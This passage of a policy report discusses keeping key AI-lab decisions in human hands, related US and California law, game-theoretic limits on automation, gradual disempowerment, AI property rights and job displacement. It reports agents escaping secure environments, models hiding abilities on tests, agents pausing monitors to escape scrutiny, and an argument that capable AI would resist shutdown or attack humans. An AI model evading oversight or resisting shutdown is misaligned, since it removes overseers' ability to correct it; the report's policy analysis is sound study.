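The summary of the Apollo report says that companies are increasingly handing over decisions such as safety assessments and deployment to AI. Its main text is more cautious, describing decisions as the least advanced of the three kinds of handover and saying that people still make the consequential ones. The 26% figure is consistent with this, because people still approve the results at AL4. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise says that people set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems.

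Who sets the direction of work may be changing. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and a person's only meaningful role was to choose the overall direction. A company that wants to reserve the larger decisions for people would do well to specify them while people still make them. Pistillo and colleagues suggest several such decisions, including the four below.

| Decision | Why a company might reserve it |
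|---|---|
| **Starting a large training run** | It is expensive and may produce abilities that nobody has tested |
| **Deploying a model, inside or outside the company** | Inside, the model may gain access to code and other agents. Outside, it can affect the public |
| **Weakening the oversight of agents** | People may never learn what the agents did in the meantime |
| **Shutting down agents or training runs** | An agent could stop a safety test or keep a faulty run going |

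They also mention approving a saved version of a model as the starting point for further training, and retiring or replacing a model.

Shutdown differs from the other decisions because waiting for a person can be more dangerous than letting software act. If only a person may stop an agent, a monitor that detects a serious problem at 3 a.m. has to wait for someone to respond. For most research agents, a better rule would let software pause a run but let only a person restart it. A mistaken pause would usually waste some computing time. The company would have to prevent software from pausing monitors or safety tests, since an agent that could pause them could escape scrutiny.

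People can keep control of authorisation more easily than of research direction. A manager can refuse to release a model, but research priorities also emerge from many small choices about which result to pursue next. In the farming trial described earlier, the agent's influence on individual steps largely predicted the final recommendation. A person who approves only the last step could find that the agents had already eliminated the alternatives. A company can limit the computing power that agents may use on experiments they choose themselves, which restricts how far they can pursue a direction before they have to ask.

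### What companies have promised to keep in human hands

Anthropic's policy on scaling up its models and OpenAI's safety procedures leave the most consequential approvals to senior people and bodies, such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees. But a company can rewrite its own policy, and outsiders do not know which decisions would stay with people no matter how capable the agents became. In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents took on more research, but it did not specify which decisions.

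Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies disclose their reserved decisions, explain how they prevent rubber-stamping, and report every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway. Companies would also report how much computing power agents can allocate at their discretion, how long people take to review and fix a problem, and how many planted errors get past both monitors and human reviewers. A US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, would write the common standard. Companies could report to the government in confidence where publication would reveal sensitive research.

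Like New York's bias audits, these disclosures would not limit what AI agents may decide, since a company could truthfully report that it reserves no decisions for humans. But they could make a later limit possible, because a regulator cannot enforce an unwritten promise. They would also let an investor or a government notice when a company removes a decision from its list.

Someone outside the company has to be able to check the reports. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. One early test of such access was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic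 removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the removal, so readers at least know that they cannot check much of the reasoning.

OpenAI agreed to something similar. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six of its staff work inside OpenAI. They are investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect it. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its access, and has already done so. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's statement that OpenAI narrowed the project, which could prevent a definite finding. Apollo has a professional interest in wider access for evaluators, but its complaint is specific enough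 for OpenAI to answer. A company that can refuse access is likely to restrict it most where the findings would be awkward for the company.

### What current law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to regulating what AI agents do inside the companies that build them. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using models inside the company. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law does not list any decisions that a person must make, so a developer could let an agent approve a training run if its published framework allowed that.

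In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency recommended that developers also be required to report levels of automation. In September the state had passed a law on independent organisations that verify AI companies' safety practices.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to assessing serious risks, including loss of control, and to sharing reports on their models with the EU's AI Office. Signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Like SB 53, the code concentrates on assessing and documenting risk. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed rules mostly don't require companies to give specific information about what they have handed over to agents.

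California is also testing what older law can do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. California alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it made misleading statements about safety. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. If the claim about misleading statements succeeds, published promises about reserved decisions will become more valuable, because breaking them could have legal consequences.

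### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would let the federal government intervene in an emergency. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It would require the largest developers to undergo continuing assessments by licensed verifiers, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*.

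The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give emergency powers to the secretary of homeland security instead. If both bills passed, Congress would need to decide which secretary takes charge when a model threatens both commerce and security.

Neither bill is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to consider it in September and to add rules on containing models. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Pistillo and colleagues still described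 both bills as proposals in November.

Emergency powers would be most useful against a company that refused to stop a dangerous project, but they would be too slow for the first hours of an incident, when only the company can act. They would also be poorly suited to the misalignment that Apollo fears. An agent that subtly altered its successor's training data would pose no imminent risk that an official could point to, and by the time the danger was obvious, the successor might already be in use. Officials would need regular information about internal work even to notice such a problem.

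Another drawback of the FRONTIER Act for supporters of state regulation is that it would override state laws that impose new duties on developers regarding risk transparency, audits and incident reports, though not consumer protection law. Companies would follow one national rule, but parts of SB 53 could lose legal force.

### Building a limit into an agent's permissions

A company can tell an agent in writing never to start a large training run. It can also configure its computers so that the agent can't start one, much as a benefits office can deny its program access to the refusals register.

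Each agent needs its own identity, so that the company's systems can distinguish it from other agents and from the employee it works for. The company then issues the agent a digital credential that specifies which files, tools and machines it may use and for how long. Whenever the agent requests something, the system that controls the resource checks the credential. For a reserved decision, that system also requires approval from a named person, through a channel the agent cannot use. It records the request in a log the agent cannot edit.

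Suppose an agent may use up to 500 hours of chip time for an experiment, and a manager must approve anything larger. The agent could still use 50,000 hours without approval by running 100 separate experiments of 500 hours each, perhaps without intending to avoid the rule. The company therefore also needs a cap on total use. Any other agents that the first one starts should share its cap and never receive wider permissions than it has.

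The monitors' settings should be under a separate account that the monitored agents cannot change. Pistillo and colleagues note that users of one tool for blocking risky actions can choose which categories it blocks and which exceptions it makes. This is convenient for ordinary programming, but an employee in a hurry could weaken oversight without anyone treating the change as a reserved decision.

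Permissions work well for decisions that involve a distinct action, such as releasing a model. They are much less useful for judging quality. An agent that may prepare training data can prepare it badly without exceeding its permissions, so somebody still has to test the data.

Blycha and colleagues also point to a legal gap. Permissions determine what an agent can access, but not under what authority it acts or who is legally responsible for it. For example, a credential might keep working after the manager who issued it has left the company. They propose registering each agent to an identified person or organisation and automatically checking the agent's legal authority each time it acts. This would help most when agents from different companies deal with one another. They acknowledge that the design still needs testing in practice.

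*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of internal environments that were supposed to be secure and entered other companies' systems. These incidents are a reason not to rely on written instructions alone. They also show that technical barriers need independent testing, because a company can be wrong about what its own agents can reach.

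### What waiting for a person costs

Reserving decisions for humans can delay research that would make AI safer. OpenAI argues that automated researchers could help to solve alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and build defences against dangerous agents. Anthropic has reported that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If some of that time would otherwise go to finding flaws in models, the waiting delays safety work too.

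The delay depends on how many decisions a company reserves for people. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the steps nobody speeds up limit how much faster a whole process can become. Suppose a project needs 95 days of work and 5 days of human decisions. If agents do the work 20 times as fast, it takes 4.75 days, and the whole project takes 9.75 days, more than half of it spent on decisions. If people keep only one day of major decisions and agents make the rest almost instantly, the project takes 5.75 days. Compared with reserving no decisions, reserving all of them roughly doubles the project's length, and reserving only the major ones adds about a fifth.

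This is a reason to reserve a short list of decisions for people rather than require human approval at every step. Caputo suggests that a company could let an AI system decide how to allocate effort in testing models for dangerous behaviour, as long as it explained its choices and a person approved very large shifts. The system could also research and propose the threshold at which a model needs a full risk assessment, but an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal.

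Even a short delay may seem too long to a company that fears a rival will overtake it. A rule that applied to all competing companies would reduce that pressure.

### Disagreement about the speed of change

The case for acting now rests partly on forecasts that companies will soon hand over the remaining functions to AI. Pistillo and colleagues say that leading companies expect to finish doing so between 2027 and 2028. OpenAI, one of their sources for this, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it describes a system that works under human supervision. A company could reach that goal and still have people making every major decision.

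Estimates of how much AI has already sped up research also vary. According to Globaia's summary, METR finds that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speedup to AI, with substantial uncertainty. It finds that AI mainly helps researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

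Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's estimate of how much AI would have to raise productivity to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic put the necessary gain at roughly ten times what it had observed, which would be about fortyfold if the observed gain were the title's fourfold figure. The post's guess is that making researchers' labour about five times as fast would be enough. If so, a company that had really achieved a fourfold gain would be close to doubling its pace.

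The disagreement over when full automation will arrive matters a good deal for costly measures, such as suspending a model's development, but less for a list of decisions reserved for people. While people still make those decisions, writing them down and building them into agents' permissions costs a company little, even if full automation turns out to be decades away. If it arrives by 2028, a company without such a list would have to work out what to reserve while its agents were already making some of the decisions.

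## Can regulation stop competition between AI and people from creating new risks?

A bank may want people to decide its loans but still hand the decisions to an AI system because a rival has done so and now answers customers faster. If every bank does this, AI takes over lending even though no bank wanted it to. A law can prevent this by holding all competitors to the same limit, provided that regulators can catch violators and the business doesn't move abroad. AI may also compete with people directly for work, energy and land, which calls for different rules.

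### Two lenders and a fine

Suppose two lenders compete for the same borrowers. Each can keep human loan officers or let an AI system decide alone. The table shows a lender's annual earnings in millions of pounds.

| | Its rival keeps human deciders | Its rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **The lender keeps human deciders** | 10 | 4 |
| **The lender automates** | 14 | 7 |

Each lender earns more by automating, whatever its rival does. It earns 14 instead of 10 if the rival keeps its loan officers, and 7 instead of 4 if the rival automates. Both lenders therefore automate and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 each by keeping their loan officers. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither lender can get out of it alone, because one that went back to loan officers would drop from 7 to 4.

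Now suppose a law requires human deciders and fines any lender that automates. Automating gains a lender 4 if its rival keeps human deciders and 3 if its rival automates. If a lender that automates is sure to be fined more than 4, the fine outweighs either gain, so both lenders keep their human deciders and earn 10. A fine of 3.5 would deter a lender whose rival had already automated but not one whose rival had kept human deciders, so one of the two would probably automate.

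If the regulator catches one violation in four, the fine must exceed 16 to deter a lender, because the lender expects to pay only a quarter of it. But a lender that breaks the law earns only 14. If it has no other assets, it can't pay more than that, so its expected penalty is at most 3.5, which is less than the 4 it gains by automating alone. More inspections would work better than a larger fine. If the regulator caught half of all violations, a fine just above 8 would be enough, and the lender could pay it. The regulator could also withdraw the lender's licence.

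Actual penalties can be much too small by this measure. California's penalty for an unchecked automated dismissal is $500. If the state catches one violation in four, the expected penalty is $125, which may be less than a thorough review costs.

The lenders' lost earnings do not justify a law by themselves. If automation makes loans cheaper, borrowers may gain everything the lenders lose, and a rule that keeps both lenders' earnings at 10 would work like a cartel. A rule would have to be justified by harm to other people, such as wrongful refusals that always affect the same group.

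A legislature could instead make firms pay for the harm they cause. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) explain that firms race to market despite known risks because they keep the profits from being first while others bear much of the harm. Liability corrects this without requiring the regulator to know in advance which uses are dangerous. Bryan and Teodoridis report that economic theory mostly favours liability over bans while a technology's effects are uncertain, and they would restrict AI developers in advance only to prevent specific, foreseeable harms.

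Nuclear power is a cautionary example. In the 1950s researchers were exploring dozens of reactor types. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted only applications for "proven reactor concepts", and light water reactors came to dominate, although even then experts did not consider them the most promising design for safety or efficiency. Lawmakers could make a similar mistake by writing today's idea of safe AI into law.

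Liability has limits too, because a firm cannot pay for harm that exceeds its assets, and people rarely sue over a wrong decision they never noticed. Bryan and Teodoridis mention a compromise from the economists Acemoglu and Lensman that would keep AI out of high-risk sectors until its use in less dangerous ones has shown that harm is unlikely.

### A country without the rule

Suppose the second lender operates from a country that allows automated lending. It automates and earns 14, while the first lender obeys the law and earns 4. Without the law, the first lender would have automated too and earned 7. The law has moved business abroad, and the borrowers who switched get automated decisions anyway. The first lender could also earn 3 more each year by moving abroad.

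Legislators can reduce this problem by applying the rule based on where the customer lives. The GDPR, for example, covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. If each lender does half its business in each country, both keep human deciders for borrowers in the first country and automate decisions for those in the second. Each lender then earns 5 from the first country and 3.5 from the second, for a total of 8.5, compared with 7 if there were no rule.

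Legal limits work for decisions about loans and jobs, because a regulator can tell where the affected person lives. They work less well for scientific research or weapons, where a country that holds back bears the disadvantage alone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that if some countries give up AI's economic benefits to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.

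### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government through ordinary competition, without any AI system trying to seize power.

The argument starts from why institutions serve people fairly well today. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of national output for over a century. A government that needs skilled taxpayers and willing soldiers has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them reasonably content.

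If AI does the work, people have less influence as workers and as consumers. Strikers lose their leverage when an employer can replace them with software, and consumers without wages have less to spend. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies may also have less need to listen to its citizens, as in some oil states whose rulers depend less on citizens' taxes. Automated police would remove another check, since human officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

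AI would also worsen existing problems where institutions reward something harmful, such as addictive entertainment, because it would pursue the reward more effectively than people do.

Finally, people who lose influence in one area can lose it in others too. A company that grows rich from automation can lobby against limits on it and pay for advertising to make those limits unpopular. Taxing the company to pay its former workers would help them, but they would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

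In the milder version of this future, people are richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or what the government does. In the extreme version, they cannot get enough food and energy to live.

### Objections to the argument

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that wages may disappear but points out that humans would still own the companies, land and machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to those owners. If they do earn something, governments can tax it. Davidson therefore expects the process to concentrate power among a few people instead of taking it from everyone.

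He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would compete until they lost control themselves. If their AI systems were truthful, these leaders would know what was coming and could agree to stop. He guesses that all humans losing power even though developers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He thinks handing decisions to a well-aligned AI system could even be an improvement, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

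Ownership may be less secure than it appears, because it depends on courts and governments to enforce it. Someone who loses their savings also cannot earn them back if their work has no market value. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its great initial wealth. Formal authority can also outlast real authority. The British king still appoints the prime minister, but voters and parties decide who it is.

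Davidson is right that the argument does not show why everyone would lose. This matters less for regulation than it might seem, because most people own little capital and would have good reason to want limits even if a few thousand shareholders and officials stayed in charge.

Jedlička (2026) makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that scenarios like this one include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that slows it, such as protest, political conflict and changing opinions of AI. Jedlička borrows a historian's metaphor that technology may open a door, but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology itself does.

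The limits described in earlier sections are examples of such resistance, since unions and patients' doctors campaigned for some of them. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they predict that companies will use their growing wealth to weaken it. Governments can find out whether this is happening by collecting the measurements they propose, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and AI's share of national output.

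### The wage at which a person can still compete

Suppose an AI chip can do in one hour the bookkeeping that would take a person five hours, to the same standard. If renting the chip costs £10 an hour, an employer will pay a bookkeeper at most £2 an hour. The highest wage at which a person can compete is the chip's hourly rent divided by the hours of human work the chip does in that hour.

That price depends on what else the chip could be doing. If drug companies would pay £100 an hour to use it for research, the bookkeeper can charge up to £20. She is worse than the AI system at both jobs, but the chip is too valuable to use for bookkeeping. Economists say she has a comparative advantage in bookkeeping, because less valuable work is lost when she does it than when the chip does.

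For this reason, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) suggests that human work could keep its value, possibly for a long time, after AI systems become better at every task. For example, people might maintain the server farms while the AI systems do something more valuable.

The argument holds only if computing power stays scarce compared with the valuable uses for it. The bookkeeper's limit falls back to £2 if companies build so many chips that an hour of computing costs £10 again, or if the price stays at £100 but better software lets each hour replace 50 hours of her work. Comparative advantage means she and the chip's owner can both gain from trading, but it does not guarantee her enough to live on. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete.

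Even a steady wage may not be enough to live on if AI drives up the price of necessities. A bookkeeper paid £20 an hour earns £700 in a 35-hour week. If rent, food and energy cost her £500 a week, she has £200 left. If the owners of data centres and automated factories bid up land and energy until the same things cost £800, she can no longer afford them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could happen in a booming economy where entertainment is nearly free.

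A shortage of computing power can both help and hurt a worker. When an hour on a chip earns £100, her wage can be higher, but the chip's owner can also pay more for electricity, which can raise the price she pays for it.

### Reserving energy and land for people

The economics writer Noah Smith has proposed reserving resources for human use, a simple rule that could keep people from becoming economically obsolete. Suppose a region generates 100 units of electricity and reserves 40 for households and businesses run by people. AI companies can bid only for the other 60, so they no longer drive up the price of the 40. Having less electricity also limits how many chips they can run, which keeps computing power scarce and helps support wages.

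Reserving electricity for households means giving up whatever AI would have done with it. If a data centre would pay £300 for a unit that is worth £100 to a household, reserving it gives up £200 of value, some of which might have been medical research. The region could avoid this loss by letting households sell their share. The data centre would get the electricity, and a household that sold a unit for £300 would be £200 better off. But this would amount to paying people, which the next section discusses, and it would no longer protect anyone whose rent or food became more expensive as a result.

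Companies would look for ways around the rule. An automated business might hire one person and claim to be run by people, so officials would need a test such as a minimum share of spending on wages. A data centre could move to another region. Reserving farmland in one country would not keep food cheap there if its farmers could export to countries where AI companies had taken over much of the land.

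Reserving large amounts of land or energy for people before AI makes necessities unaffordable would impose costs for little benefit. A legislature could instead pass a rule now that reserves them only if rent, food and energy rise above a set share of an ordinary household's income. The rule would then already be law before AI companies became rich enough to block it.

### Whether AI systems should own property

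An AI system that could own property could bid for land on its own behalf. AI systems cannot own property under current law because they are themselves the property of companies. Two American states, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, made this explicit by passing laws that deny legal personhood to AI. In 2025, an Ohio legislator proposed also barring AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors.

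Such laws support Davidson's claim that income would still go to humans, since an AI system that cannot own anything cannot keep what it earns. Kulveit and colleagues list restrictions on AI ownership among the measures that could help. The laws also stop a company from blaming a harmful decision on an AI system as if it were a separate person.

Salib and Goldstein argue that denying rights to highly capable AI systems would be dangerous. They mean future systems that can plan over long periods, have some power to act in the world and pursue goals that differ from ours. The owner of such a system would want to shut it down or retrain it, and the system would have a reason to resist.

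They describe conflict between humans and AI systems as another prisoner's dilemma. If the two sides leave each other alone, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If one attacks while the other does nothing, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is therefore better for each side whatever the other does. Threats of punishment would not deter the AI system, because it already expects its owner to shut it down.

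Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, much as corporations can. People could then trade with them, for instance exchanging computing time for a cancer drug. Each exchange brings each side a gain of only 3, but after 1,667 exchanges each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking the other. An AI system with property would also have something to lose, so courts could deter it with fines.

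The calculation leaves out discounting, or giving less weight to gains that arrive later or may never arrive. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more exchanges, but if the discount is large enough, no number of exchanges is enough. Suppose that after each exchange, trade has a 0.1% chance of ending for good, perhaps because people have nothing left to sell. The expected number of exchanges is then 1,000, worth 3,000 to each side, which is less than the 5,000 gained by attacking. Trade is worth more than attacking only if the chance is below 0.06%. The payoffs are illustrative, so the exact threshold doesn't matter, but the argument depends heavily on trade lasting.

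Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail if human work became worthless to AI systems. Contracts also wouldn't remove every reason to fight, because each side would still do better to attack if it expected the other to attack.

Peace could also leave people with very little. In another example, Salib and Goldstein suppose that a war would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that. But if the AI systems had a 90% chance of winning, they could expect 72% from fighting, and they would accept peace only if people kept less than 28%.

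Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems rights to improve themselves, to reproduce and to have comprehensive privacy, because an AI system could use these rights to become much more powerful without people noticing. Their framework does not settle whether AI systems should be able to vote.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a type of corporation for AI agents called an "A-corp". The paper responds to the concern that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by arguing that humans would still vote, regulate AI and redistribute its earnings. This is a reasonable answer while governments depend on voters, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that automation would weaken that dependence.

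Denying an AI system legal personhood does not stop it from controlling money in practice. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, on "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power beyond human control. Such an agent might use a willing person's bank account even if the law did not let it own money. Banks and cloud companies would have to check who was really giving the instructions.

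Denying personhood to current systems has few drawbacks, because a company can already make contracts through an AI agent and remain responsible for them. Salib and Goldstein's argument concerns systems powerful enough to threaten people, and giving those systems property could make them more powerful. A legislature could leave room for their proposal by setting a date to review its ban on AI ownership. Before the review, it could fund trials in which an AI system trades from a small account that a human owner can close.

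### The limits OpenAI proposed in November 2026

AI companies face a version of the lenders' problem, since each may want to slow down but fears that its rivals will not. In a post quoted by Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In June 2026, he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for an international body that could slow development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

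On 22 November Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits they would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in another post that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it far surpassed human understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improved.

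Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further major abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

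This measure has the advantage that nobody has to guess which dangerous ability will appear next. Davidmanheim (2026) points out a difficulty in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*: companies cut text into pieces of different sizes. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 140. If one company cuts the passage into 140 pieces and the other into 200, their losses per piece are 1.0 and 0.7. The second company would seem to have reached Pachocki's range even though its model is no better. Companies could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

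Companies would also need to use the same test. The Rupture Brief reports that each company measures its loss on its own private code. An independent evaluator could test all of them on the same text and keep it secret, because a company that obtained the text could train on it and distort the result.

Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan raised a more serious objection on 4 December. Perplexity measures a model after its first stage of training, but companies then improve it through reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring outputs. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on the first stage alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

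Pachocki mentioned "other measurements", so the limits could include tests of finished models. Those tests have a weakness too, because a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. A limit that applied when a model crossed either threshold would be harder to avoid than one based on a single number.

Enforcement is the larger gap. According to The Rupture Brief, the two November posts from OpenAI name no outside verifier or government overseer, whereas Kaplan's post discusses evaluators who work inside companies. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. This is some evidence that it would accept a limit, but a company can end a voluntary pause when a rival catches up. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including ones that anyone can download, to approach today's most advanced systems.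 An agreement among a few companies would not bind the developers of those models.

### Comparing the instruments

Common legal limits apply to every firm that makes a certain kind of decision. Reserved roles go further by keeping particular jobs, such as judge or police officer, for humans. Resource reservations and agreements between AI companies limit what AI systems consume and how capable they become.

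| Instrument | What it can prevent | What it costs | How people can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Common limits in law** | Firms automating harmful decisions only because rivals do | Slower service, and more errors where AI decides better | Rubber-stamping, or moving abroad |
| **Reserved roles** | Institutions ceasing to depend on people | Wages for work that AI could do more cheaply | Hiring someone to sign what an AI system wrote |
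| **Resource reservations** | AI companies pricing people out of necessities | The value of what AI would have produced | Resale, sham human businesses, or moving abroad |
| **Agreements between AI companies** | Companies racing ahead of their safety methods | Delays to useful research | Gaming the measure, secret training, or staying outside the agreement |

All four become harder to enforce as AI improves. If a better system raised the earnings of a lender that automates alone from 14 to 30, a fine that was certain to be imposed would have to exceed 20 instead of 4 to deter it. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed 80. Kulveit and colleagues call measures that limit AI's influence stopgaps because the more value a limit prevents, the more firms gain by avoiding it. Legislators can keep fines from falling behind by tying them to turnover, as the GDPR does,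 but this will achieve little if inspectors rarely find violations.

Reserving roles for people is most useful where their participation checks power, as in the army and the police. Reserving bookkeeping for people would protect some incomes but do little to keep a government accountable. If the aim is to support bookkeepers, paying them directly may cost less than banning better software.

An agreement between AI companies is probably the quickest way to set limits, because only a few companies build the most capable models. The agreement could count as a cartel under competition law, so the companies may need a government's permission. The government could require outside inspection as a condition and then write the same limits into law for developers that refused to join.

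## What are people owed when AI takes their work or wrongs them?

A bookkeeper whose employer replaces her with software that works well can easily prove she lost income, but usually nobody has broken the law, so she has no right to payment beyond any severance. A man falsely accused of owing the state money because of faulty software has suffered a legal wrong and has a right to payment, though he may struggle to prove his case.

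### How many people have lost work to AI

Displacement, the loss of work or income because an AI system now does the task, is hard to see in overall employment figures. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that unemployment fell to 4% that month, even though hiring fell short of the 90,000 new jobs forecasters had expected.

American employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced from January to November 2026, up from 54,694 a year earlier (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). But *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts all announced cuts at 692,510, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. AI's share rose to 21% partly because cuts for other reasons halved. The figures also depend on which reasons employers choose to give. Some may blame AI for cuts that weak sales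 would have forced anyway, while others may not mention AI because they want to avoid bad publicity.

The clearest signs of displacement concern young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied payroll records of millions of Americans up to June 2026 and found no widespread displacement. However, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones, mostly because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The gap shrinks after controlling for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI, so the paper does not claim that AI caused it.

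Other researchers have found little effect of AI on employment. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) compared graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 with that of earlier summers and other groups. They found no significant rise, even after counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one. An October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

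These results can be consistent with the payroll study. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, which lowers employment in programming without raising unemployment.

Slower hiring affects other workers too. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022 because people take longer to find work, not because more of them lose their jobs. But *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) shows that workers with little exposure to AI account for about half of the overall fall in job-finding since mid-2023, so AI cannot be the only cause.

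*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from pre-pandemic growth. The researchers who produced the estimate caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers in which only about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% said they had got one that did not exist before AI. The survey cannot count people who missed out on a job because of AI, since they don't know which job they would have had. This also makes them hard to compensate, because most schemes pay people for a job they once held.

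### Why the winners do not pay the losers

Suppose an accounting firm pays ten bookkeepers £30,000 a year each, then replaces them with an AI system that costs £60,000 a year. The firm saves £240,000 a year. Competition forces it to pass £140,000 of this on to customers through lower fees, and the owners keep £100,000. All ten bookkeepers find other jobs, but at £22,000, so together they lose £80,000 a year.

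The gains exceed the losses by £160,000, so the owners and customers could repay the bookkeepers in full and still be better off. Economists call such a change a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, whether or not the bookkeepers are repaid.

Nothing in the market makes the owners compensate the bookkeepers. The firm bought the bookkeepers' work month by month and never promised to keep buying it. Customers see a lower bill and do not know whose lost wages made it possible. If the owners did compensate the bookkeepers voluntarily, rivals that paid nothing could undercut them.

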